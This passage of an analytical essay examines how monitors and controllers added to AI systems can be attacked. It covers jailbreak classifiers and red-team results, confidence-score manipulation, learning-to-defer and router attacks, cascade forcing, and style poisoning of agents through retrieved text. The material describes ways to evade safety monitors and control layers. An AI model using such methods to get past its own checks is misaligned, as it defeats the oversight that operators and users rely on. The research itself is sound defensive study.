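average over *i* of [loss(*x*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ; *c*ᵢ)) + *α* × cost(*c*ᵢ)] + *β* × ‖*π*‖

The loss measures mistakes, the cost measures the resources that the mode uses, and ‖*π*‖ is the complexity or overhead of the controller. The constants *α* and *β* weight the resources and the overhead relative to mistakes. A system with no controller is the special case in which *c* never changes and the overhead is zero. Chuprov and colleagues argue that adding a controller can lower the total despite its overhead.

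In an example with invented numbers, one mode uses 1 unit of compute and answers the easy 80 percent of questions correctly. Another uses 10 units and answers every question correctly. Each mistake has a loss of 1, and *α* is 0.03.

- Always using the cheap mode scores 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23.
- Always using the expensive mode scores 0.3.
- A perfect controller, which uses the expensive mode only for hard questions, scores 0.03 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.084 plus its overhead.

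The controller is worth having as long as its overhead is below 0.146.

But if an attacker makes hard questions look easy and easy ones look hard, the controller uses the resource-intensive mode only on easy questions, and the system gets every hard question wrong. The score rises to 0.2 + 0.03 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.446, which is worse than using either mode all the time. The formula accounts for the resources needed to run the controller but not for the effects of such an attack. A designer could include these attacks among the inputs being averaged, but the paper doesn't.

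### A federated learning test

The paper's evidence on security comes from federated learning, a way for many organizations to train one model without sharing their data. Each organization, called a client, trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which combines the clients' updates. Chuprov and colleagues treat the clients' training as the object level and the server's evaluation of their updates as the meta level. The server can accept, reject or reweight an update.

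Researchers trained an image classifier on retinal scans, with 20 clients over 20 rounds. Four of the clients had flipped all the labels in their data, as a saboteur might. The researchers compared six methods of combining the clients' updates. Two, Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, failed to exclude all the bad clients in some rounds, and the resulting models never reached losses as low as the others did. The model learned fastest with a method based on a PID controller, a standard tool for keeping machinery at a set point. This method worked best when the cut-off for excluding a client was 2.5 standard deviations.

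The paper describes these results but does not give the losses or exclusion rates. For details, it refers readers to a companion paper, *InteFL Framework* (Korobeinikov, Zatsarenko and colleagues, 2026), which presents the software used in the experiment.

The study supports the claim that a server that checks updates well can keep out crude sabotage. It doesn't test whether the check creates new ways to attack, because the four bad clients attacked the model and didn't try to manipulate the check. A cleverer client might send updates that look normal, or try to make honest clients look suspicious. Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that defences of this kind can exclude honest clients by accident, which makes the model worse. Inspecting each client's update may also expose private information.

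The veto argument also fits federated learning poorly, even though the server only rejects or reweights updates. A model trained on a subset of the updates doesn't produce a subset of the original outputs. If the server excludes the only hospital that treats a rare eye disease, the resulting model may make mistakes that a model trained on everyone's data would not.

Chuprov and colleagues accept that monitors make mistakes. They write that in two existing systems, the model that triggers a correction is "itself susceptible to errors", and they name the study of metacognitive failure as a research challenge. They also cite a result that accurate error detection can make overall performance worse if the system has no good way to choose a replacement for a rejected answer.

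But they treat these failures as accidents. In their section on alternative views, they answer three objections: that cheaper computing will make careful use of resources unnecessary, that checking answers afterwards is enough, and that AI already has metacognition under other names. None of these is about attacks on the added layer, and they don't raise the issue in their research agenda either. There they call for "robust and efficient" cues, but mostly mean signals that are reliable and quick to compute. Wei and colleagues had earlier listed five general challenges for metacognitive AI, and they didn't include attacks on the monitor either.

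### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped

The best measurements of what a monitor adds come from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. Both were trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow.

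Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts, some of them designed to get past classifiers. Adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, which means they stopped about 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers required 23.7 percent more computation. They also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

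Human attackers tested the classifiers harder in a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, when 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question. Anthropic points out that participants had an automated grader to tell them how they were doing and faced classifiers that it left unchanged all week, advantages that real attackers would not have.

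*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the successor. They first replaced the input and output classifiers with one "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the request. To save computing power, they then added a smaller classifier that screens conversations first and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a probe does this screening, and a second classifier helps judge the roughly 5.5 percent of traffic that the probe flags.

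Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system at each stage. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
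| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that monitoring now takes less computing. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds about 1 percent, which removes one of the main practical objections to monitoring everything.

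The gain in security is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, they would still produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

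In the newer paper's comparison, the final version refused about a third less ordinary traffic than the 2025 design, 0.05 percent compared with 0.073 percent. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop in refusals because it measures from an earlier figure of 0.38 percent. The final version refused slightly more than the two designs in between.

More protection can mean more false alarms, as later happened with Fable 5. Poireault reports that, according to Anthropic, its new classifier stopped the jailbreak that led to the export controls in over 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

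### A model that checks its own answers

Systems in which the base model monitors itself have also reduced harmful answers. Huang and Nonato de Paula tested their defence on seven small open models with 7 billion parameters each. In the basic version, an added instruction tells the model to answer the question, rate the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 10, and refuse if the rating is above 0. In the enhanced version, the model writes five answers and refuses if it rates any of them above 0. The table gives the percentage of 720 malicious prompts that each model resisted.

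| Model | No defence | One answer checked | Five answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 13.1 | 74.4 | 81.3 |
| ChatGLM3 | 51.9 | 84.0 | 98.5 |
| Falcon | 11.7 | 36.9 | 48.6 |
| Mistral | 14.3 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen | 70.1 | 96.7 | 99.3 |
| Vicuna | 39.4 | 77.4 | 97.1 |
| Zephyr | 11.5 | 79.6 | 66.3 |

Every model did better with either version than with no defence, and the gains were large for a change that requires no training and no second model. But all the prompts in the test were malicious, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The prompts also came from existing datasets, so the attackers had not adapted to the defence.

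Zephyr's result shows a weakness in the veto argument. Because a single bad rating is enough for a refusal, checking five answers should catch at least as many attacks as checking one, but Zephyr's score fell by 13 points, from 79.6 percent. Huang and Nonato de Paula suggest that the enhanced version's added complexity affects some models. The formula assumes that the monitor only filters answers and leaves the base model unchanged, but in practice the monitor is a longer prompt, which changes what the model writes. The system was still much safer than with no defence.

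Anthropic has deployed a self-checking monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), that avoids this problem by waiting until the model has replied. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It states what kind of harm is involved, if any, and gives the conversation a priority for human review. The assessment needs little extra computation because it reuses work already done to process the conversation.

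On Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

A 1 percent false positive rate can still produce many false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. These errors do much less damage if flags go to a reviewer, who can start with the high-priority cases, than if every flag stops a user's work.

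## Changing a model's confidence without changing its answer

A confidence score is the simplest test of the inheritance argument because the base model computes it without a second network or extra training data that could add other weaknesses. If changing the score lets an attacker cause harm they couldn't cause with the model alone, then a monitor isn't harmless just because it shares the model's weaknesses.

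### How a score decides which answers to accept

Two numbers describe how well selective prediction works. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the system accepts its answer to input *x* and 0 when it abstains, then

coverage = average of *g*(*x*)

selective risk = average of [error(*x*) × *g*(*x*)] ÷ coverage

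where error(*x*) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers the risk too. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the curve of an image classifier that is right about 95 percent of the time. If it answers only for the 80 percent of images it is most confident about, it is right 99.5 percent of the time.

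Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the two it gets wrong have the lowest confidence scores. An attacker swaps the highest and lowest scores without changing any answers. The table shows the error rate among the accepted answers, and its last column shows the rate when an attacker reverses the whole ranking.

| Answers accepted | Original scores | Two scores swapped | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
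| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model is 80 percent accurate in every column, but a single swap raises the average error rate over all ten levels of coverage, known as the area under the risk-coverage curve, from 3.1 percent to 31.4 percent. The swap also lowers AUROC, another common measure, from 1 to 0.44. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5.

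Calibration is a separate property. When a well-calibrated model reports 80 percent confidence, it is right 80 percent of the time. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping predictions with similar scores. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the answers in the same order. A system that accepts the five highest-scoring answers would still accept the same five, while one that accepts anything above 0.8 would reject every answer.

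### Why the score moves more easily than the answer

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two leading answers tie. Suppose a classifier gives a photo a 90 percent chance of being a cat and 10 percent of being a dog. To change the answer, an attacker has to alter the photo enough to bring "cat" below 50 percent, which moves the photo across the boundary. A smaller change can bring "cat" down to 70 percent, which is enough to get the answer rejected if the system rejects answers below 80 percent. If the answer is wrong, the attacker can instead move the photo further from the boundary to make the classifier more confident in it.

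Keeping the answer fixed leaves the score a lot of room. With *K* possible answers, the leading one can have any confidence from just above 1/*K* up to 1. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out how bad calibration can get within these limits. If the classifier's accuracy is *q*, the worst attack gives wrong answers a confidence of 1 and right answers a confidence of 1/*K*. The calibration error is then

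(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (1 − 1/*K*) = 1 − *q*/*K*

For a classifier with 100 possible answers and 88 percent accuracy, that is 0.991, almost the maximum of 1, without a single changed answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv point out two more advantages for the attacker. An ordinary attack fails unless it changes the model's answer, but an attack on confidence does some damage as soon as the model is more confident in one of its wrong answers than in one of its right ones. And because the answers stay the same, a company that watches for drops in accuracy won't see any.

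### Experiments on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Before the attack, one of the networks, EfficientNetB0, was 77.67 percent accurate and had an average selective risk of 6.9 percent. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The average risk rose to 18.5 percent when the attacker could see only the network's predicted labels and used other networks to plan the attack. It rose to 55.3 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Accuracy stayed at 77.67 percent in both cases, but with full knowledge, almost all of the network's most confident 20 percent of predictions were wrong.

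They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in component that decides when to abstain. In one version, targeting this component raised errors among accepted answers from 0.67 percent to 7.72 percent. Targeting the classifier's ordinary confidence score instead raised them slightly more, to 8.29 percent. This supports the inheritance argument, since the more effective attack on the monitor went through the base model.

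The attacker needs to know which answers are right in order to push each score in the harmful direction, which limits the attack in practice. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model as a guide. Some attackers don't need this knowledge because they only want to raise confidence in one kind of answer, whether or not it is right.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, divided attacks on a model's confidence by the property they damage. Making a system overconfident damages integrity because mistakes get through, while making it underconfident damages availability because people or software disregard good output. They tested only attacks that cause overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, their attacks lowered the networks' uncertainty without reducing accuracy. They then mixed in images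 from categories the networks had never seen, which a good uncertainty score should flag. Under strong attacks, the systems began rejecting familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

The two studies seem to disagree about ensembles, groups of networks that average their predictions. Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tried, while Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. But Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles mainly with dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and they measured how far an attacker could lower the uncertainty rather than how badly the ranking suffered.

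Obadinma and colleagues also tested underconfidence and gave the attacker less information. In their main attacks, the attacker could only submit images and read the resulting scores. On German traffic signs, the attack raised the calibration error of a classifier with 97.2 percent accuracy from 0.019 to 0.419 and lowered its average confidence from 98 percent to 60 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, a similar classifier's calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.606, typically after about 40 queries per image, and in both tests every predicted label stayed the same.

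Lowering confidence took far fewer queries than raising it. For one network, moving a score of about 80 percent down by ten points took 9 queries on average, and moving it up by ten points took 56. For scores of about 90 percent, lowering took 20 queries and raising took 884. An attacker can therefore make a system reject good answers more easily than accept bad ones, at least when the classifier is already confident.

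Standard defences did poorly. A detector that recognised ordinary adversarial images in CIFAR-100 with 98 percent accuracy was only 65.5 percent accurate on the images that Obadinma and colleagues had altered. The table gives results for several defences on that dataset.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling, which rescales all scores after training | 88.0% | 0.643 |
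| Training on ordinary adversarial images | 79.0% | 0.431 |
| Training on images that attack confidence | 84.2% | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling, which squeezes low scores into a higher range | 88.0% | 0.218 |

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues invented, looks best partly because of how they measured success. The method raises low scores in general, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it should leave the ranking of the scores much as the attacker left it, so a system that relies on the ranking would gain little.

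These classifiers are small and old by 2026 standards, and later work has made some progress on training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) finds that how well an image classifier resists attacks on its answers is only weakly related to how well its uncertainty identifies the wrong ones. One training method improved robustness from 68.05 to 69.90 percent but made the uncertainty slightly worse. The paper's proposed method, evidential adversarial training, improved both. So a developer can't assume that hardening the base model also hardens its confidence score, but may be able to train for both.

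### Confidence that a language model states in words

Many commercial language models don't reveal their internal probabilities, so developers ask them to state their confidence as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a prompt can lower that percentage. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets, one of them medical. They ran most of the tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and a smaller set on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

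One attack replaced, reordered or removed words while keeping the meaning similar. It lowered the model's stated confidence on 42.5 percent of questions, by an average of 17.6 percentage points on those questions, or 7.6 points across all questions. Another attack added a fixed phrase to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B, but the average drop was 10.3 points for that model and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. In tests of rewording and typos, average drops for the two larger models were between 4 and 7 points.

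Unlike the attacks in the image experiments, these attacks often changed the answer too. The rewording attack changed 42 percent of the originally right answers and 74 percent of the originally wrong ones. Where the added phrase affected confidence most, it also changed every answer that had been right. The study shows that attackers can shift stated confidence, but not that they can do so without also changing answers.

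The stated confidence was often harder to change than the answer. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of a question one by one, average confidence changed by less than 15 percent even with most of the question gone. A score that hardly depends on the question can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones, so its stability offers no protection. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Such a score is of little use to the developer, and an attacker would gain little by corrupting it.

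Obadinma and Zhu then tried defences designed for jailbreaks. One paraphrases each prompt before the model sees it, and another, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to the prompt. Both are meant to disrupt the attacker's wording, but they failed because stated confidence is sensitive to wording in general. Paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 24.8 points on one set of unattacked questions, a larger shift than most of the attacks produced. Filters that look for unnatural or suspicious text usually missed the attacks, which used fairly natural language.

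AI agents that read web pages face a similar problem, and the attacker needs less access. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models that choose actions without reasoning first, on pages containing planted text. Across eight combinations of model and text, the calibration error ranged from 6.9 to 52.8 percent, and it exceeded 38 percent in six of them. In one case the model was right 36.6 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 76 percent. The confidence check failed to help because wrong actions could pass even a strict threshold, but the planted text also changed the model's actions, so it would have harmed a user with no check too. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, reports that researchers usually evaluate confidence-based abstention only on benign inputs, so this kind of failure is easy to miss.

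### The same answer, word for word

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence from the answer most cleanly. The researchers attacked four models that answer questions about images, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on three sets of 1,000 questions each. Half of each model's answers in each set were right. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. After every attack, the researchers ran the model again and kept the altered image only if the whole answer was identical to the original.

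The tests covered seven ways of reading confidence from the model, including the probability of the answer and probes on the model's activations. Before the attack, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower, so wrong answers almost always received higher confidence scores than right ones. The AUROC fell below chance in 83 of 84 combinations of score, model and question set.

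That attacker knew which answers were right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't, and simply lowered high scores and raised low ones. For the two scores that allowed a fair test, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The need for correct answers, which limited the 2021 attack, is therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed.

An attacker with full access to a network can change almost any number inside it, so the result may not be specific to confidence. Even when the words of an answer stay fixed, the probabilities of all the other possible words can change. The researchers therefore repeated the attack with a tight limit on changes to the full set of probabilities, and 62 percent of the effect remained for one of the probes.

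The single exception, a probe on the model Molmo2-4B, helps explain when a score survives. Two images can both get the answer "yes", rightly in one case and wrongly in the other, and then only the score can tell the two answers apart. If *w* is the fraction of right-and-wrong pairs that share an answer, then

AUROC = *w* × AUROC(same answer) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC(different answers)

For the surviving probe, the AUROC was 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.52, barely above chance. The model InternVL3.5-2B had almost the same *w* on those questions, 0.498, but an AUROC of 0.002. The AUROCs differed because of how far the attacker could move each score without changing the answer.

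Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried training probes to resist the attack, but the probes became less informative as they became more robust. On one set of questions, the lightest version of this training gave an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 with one. Heavier training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.629. A probe's only input is the model's activations, so it becomes more robust by relying less on the parts that an attacker can change, and those parts also carry much of the useful information.

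Asking a second model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. The second model's average AUROC was 0.66 without an attack and 0.57 on images designed to fool the first model. It fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full knowledge of the second model.

The attack has to be worked out separately for each image and doesn't transfer from one model to another, so it mainly threatens models whose weights anyone can download. Compressing the image shrank the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two thirds. On long answers, the trained probes stayed above chance for two of the four models. The researchers didn't test methods that ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers.

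### A score that something acts on

The inheritance argument is right that these weaknesses come from the base model. The altered pixels and words change that model's own computation, and would distort its confidence just as much if nobody read the score.

But the attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues does harm only when a confidence check uses the score. The model gives the same answer for the altered image as for the original, so without a check the user is unaffected, but a check can make the system withhold a right answer. The attacker, the access and the model are the same in both cases, so under the test of newness the check creates a new exposure, though the underlying weakness is inherited.

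Raising the confidence score of a wrong answer can get it past a check, but without the check the user would have received that answer anyway. Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a check that normally let through 10 percent of wrong answers. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one test, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4 percent to 18.2 percent, compared with 50 percent if every answer had been accepted. After adjusting for each model's normal error rate, they found that an attack aimed at the check left accepted answers less accurate than having no check in all 12 combinations of model and question set. The check still released no wrong answer that the base model would have withheld. Accuracy fell below the unchecked level because the system also rejected right answers.

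High scores can cause new harm when a system uses them to choose among cases instead of just blocking some. Suppose the system can accept only five of the ten answers in the earlier example. Five picked at random would include one of the two wrong answers on average, but the top five from a reversed ranking would include both. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Someone who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the scores of applicants likely to default.

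People also act on these scores. Ledda and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines need a closer look. An attacker could waste the doctor's time by making good outlines look uncertain, or make a bad outline look certain so that the doctor checks it less carefully than they would have without a score. Obadinma and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on an AI system when it reported high confidence.

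A low score can also send a case to another model or person, which gives the attacker some influence over who handles it. Even a score that only goes into a log can cause harm later if a developer uses the log to choose a new threshold.

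## Steering what the system does with its self-assessment

The veto argument fails for a controller that can pass a case on, because the system may then release answers that the base model would never have given. An attacker who can steer the controller could send a case to an expert who knows nothing about it, or make an agent check its work too much or too little.

### Learning to defer

In learning-to-defer, developers train a controller to choose who handles each case. In the two-stage version, they first train the base model and choose the experts, which may be other models or people. They then keep these fixed and train only the controller, called the rejector, *r*, which scores each candidate for the input *x* and sends the case to the one with the highest score. A hospital might use such a system to assign routine scans to a model and unusual ones to specialists.

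Giving a case to candidate *j* has a cost, *c*ⱼ, made up of the harm from any mistake and the fee for consulting *j*. In a simple classification task with no fees, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The rejector's loss on a case is the cost of whichever candidate it picks:

deferral loss = *c*ⱼ, where *j* = *r*(*x*)

The best possible rejector picks the candidate with the lowest expected cost. The loss jumps when the rejector changes its choice, which makes it hard to minimize directly. Developers therefore train with a smoother substitute, Φ(*r*, *x*, *j*), which is large when the rejector scores candidate *j* low compared with the others.

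### Two attacks on the rejector

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) defines two attacks on this kind of system. In both, the attacker replaces the input *x* with an altered input *x*′ within a small distance *γ* of it. Let *τ*ⱼ be the total cost of all the candidates except *j*.

- In an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses *x*′ to maximize the sum over all *j* of *τ*ⱼ × Φ(*r*, *x*′, *j*).
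- In an attack targeted at candidate *t*, the attacker chooses *x*′ to minimize *τ*ₜ × Φ(*r*, *x*′, *t*).

The weight *τ*ⱼ is largest for the best candidate, because it leaves out that candidate's own low cost. The untargeted attack therefore gains most by lowering the best candidate's score. The targeted attack makes the rejector prefer *t*. Montreuil and colleagues suggest that an attacker might choose the targeted attack because a partner among the experts charges for each case.

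They tested the attacks on the 100 image categories of CIFAR-100, with a base model and three simulated experts. The experts covered 58, 47 and 5 categories. Each was right 94 percent of the time in its own categories and guessed at random elsewhere. The table compares each candidate's accuracy alone with the whole system's accuracy when the attacker steered images towards that candidate.

| Candidate | Accuracy alone | System accuracy when targeted |
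|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.0% | 61.1% |
| First expert | 53.9% | 54.4% |
| Second expert | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Third expert | 5.8% | 13.4% |

Without an attack, the system was 72.8 percent accurate. In the first three rows, its accuracy under attack is close to that of the targeted candidate, as we would expect if the system sent almost every image to that candidate. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 17.2 percent.

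### Accurate experts, wrong cases

This failure can happen without any expert getting worse at its own task, because an expert's accuracy depends on which images it receives. The third expert, for example, is right on 94 percent of images from its 5 categories and about 1 percent of the rest, so its expected accuracy on all images is 0.05 × 94 + 0.95 × 1, or about 5.7 percent.

In a simpler example with invented numbers, a clinic receives 50 photos of rashes and 50 of moles. It has one specialist for each, who is right on 94 percent of the photos in their specialty and 10 percent of the others.

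| Allocation | Rashes right | Moles right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each photo goes to the right specialist | 47 | 47 | 94 |
| All photos go to the rash specialist | 47 | 5 | 52 |
| The two groups are swapped | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If the clinic tested each specialist on their own kind of photo, both would score 94 percent in all three situations. The clinic would find the problem only by checking who received which photo. In the second row, the rash specialist also sees twice as many photos, and earns twice as much if the clinic pays per photo.

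The example assumes that the attack doesn't affect the specialists' skills. Montreuil and colleagues assume the same when they calculate every candidate's answers from the original image. This is reasonable for a human expert, who is unlikely to notice a tiny change in some pixels. It is less reasonable for the base model, because an attacker who can alter images to fool a rejector can often fool an ordinary image classifier the same way. Montreuil and colleagues reply that developers can strengthen each candidate separately before deployment. If a developer did this but left the rejector undefended, the rejector would be an easier target than the candidates.

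### Training a rejector to resist

Their defence, called SARD, trains the rejector to keep its preferences stable when the input changes slightly. Let Δ(*x*, *j*) be the list of gaps between *j*'s score and every other candidate's score. For each candidate, the training loss is

Φ(*r*/*ρ*, *x*, *j*) + *ν* × max‖Δ(*x*′, *j*) − Δ(*x*, *j*)‖

The first term rewards good allocation on the original input. The second penalizes the largest change in the score gaps that an attacker could cause within distance *γ*. The constants *ρ* and *ν* balance the two terms. The method weights each candidate's loss by *τ*ⱼ and sums the results.

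The paper also proves a guarantee for a closely related loss. Suppose the base model's expected cost is within *ε*₀ of the best possible, and the rejector's training loss is within *ε*₁ of its own best possible value. Then, under some technical conditions and with the usual logarithmic form of Φ, the system's expected loss under attack is at most

*ε*₀ + 0.69 × *ε*₁

above the lowest that any rejector and base model could achieve under attack. This means that a developer who trains well enough will get close to the best available defence, but the best available defence may still be poor. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than *γ*. It is also weaker for the loss that SARD actually uses, because the bound compares that loss with the minimum of the related one, and the gap between them may never shrink to zero.

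The table shows how the system did on three tasks, with an ordinary rejector and with SARD, before and after an untargeted attack.

| Task | Base model alone | Ordinary rejector | Ordinary, attacked | SARD | SARD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (accuracy) | 61.0% | 72.8% | 17.2% | 67.0% | 49.8% |
| Predicting house prices (error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
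| Finding objects in photos (average precision) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |

SARD worked very well on house prices and fairly well on finding objects. On images, it lowered normal accuracy by 5.8 points, and the system under attack was still less accurate than the base model was on unaltered images. If attacks on the rejector were common and attacks on the base model were rare, the developer would do better to remove the rejector.

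Newer controllers make more decisions. The one in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) is trained to choose both an expert and the information that expert receives, such as retrieved passages. The paper doesn't study attacks, but an attacker could try to make the controller give wrong information to an expert it has chosen correctly.

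### Getting the expensive model for the cheap price

Many companies use deferral to save money. In a cascade, a cheap, weak model answers first, and the system passes the question to an expensive, strong model if the weak model's confidence is below a threshold. A router instead estimates how hard the question is and chooses a model before either has answered.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, distinguish attacks on this choice from attacks on the answer. They call the part of a system that decides which models to use its "control plane", which has integrity if it can keep to the operator's policy, such as sending no more than a certain share of questions to the strong model. An attacker might violate the policy to run up a company's bills or to use the strong model for less than it normally costs. If an app charges 1 cent for a question that would cost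 5 cents to put to the strong model directly, a user saves up to 4 cents each time the app sends such a question to the strong model.

Adding specially chosen text to the question worked, including on commercial routers, while telling the router that the question was complex did not work well. The added text did not make the strong model's answers worse. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested four routers, each set to send half of ordinary questions to the strong model. Against one of them, attacks meant to raise costs succeeded every time on nearly all the question sets. The paper proposes adding another monitor to screen questions before they reach the router. This monitor caught over 99 percent of existing attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of ordinary questions on average.

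*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on cascades that answer questions about images. The attacker needs access to the weak model, or one from the same family, but doesn't need to know how the cascade measures confidence or what threshold it uses. Adding a patterned border to the image lowered one weak model's average probability for its answer from 0.87 to 0.04 on a set of university-level questions, and another's from 0.73 to 0.09. The border left the middle of the image intact, so the strong model could still answer. The attack exploits the same weakness as the earlier attacks on confidence scores, but here the user wants the low score.

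An attacker can also try to keep a question away from the strong model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked the weak model and the component that judges its answers together, so that the cascade would accept wrong answers. Across 33 cascades, the largest fall in accuracy was 84.6 percent. Attacks meant to increase computation raised token use by up to 148.9 percent and running time by up to 108.9 percent. These are worst cases, and the main attacker had full knowledge of the smaller models and the decision rule.

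A suppressed deferral is a new harm if the company would otherwise have used only the strong model, because its users are now exposed to the weak model's mistakes. If the alternative was the weak model alone, the company loses only the improvement it hoped to get from deferral.

### How much an agent checks its work

AI agents also decide how much to verify before they answer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found fewer attacks on the stage where an agent evaluates its own output than on any other stage. Its main example of a "metacognitive attack" changes the tone of the text an agent retrieves. The survey reports that this raised token use by up to 194 percent or cut accuracy by about 22 percent.

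Both numbers come from *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (Zhou and Wang, 2025). The agents answered questions using five retrieved documents, one of which the researchers had rewritten to sound either hesitant or overconfident. The hesitant version was meant to make the agent check too much, and the overconfident version too little. The researchers tested both versions on three kinds of agent: a basic agent that alternates between thinking and searching, a self-critical agent that also reviews its own progress, and a branching agent that generates several next steps and scores them.

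| Agent | Tokens, normal → hesitant text | Accuracy, normal → hesitant text | Accuracy, normal → overconfident text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,100 → 4,300 | 84% → 83% | 72% → 55% |
| Self-critical | 4,500 → 13,100 | 87% → 85% | 75% → 58% |
| Branching | 15,200 → 32,400 | 89% → 88% | 78% → 62% |

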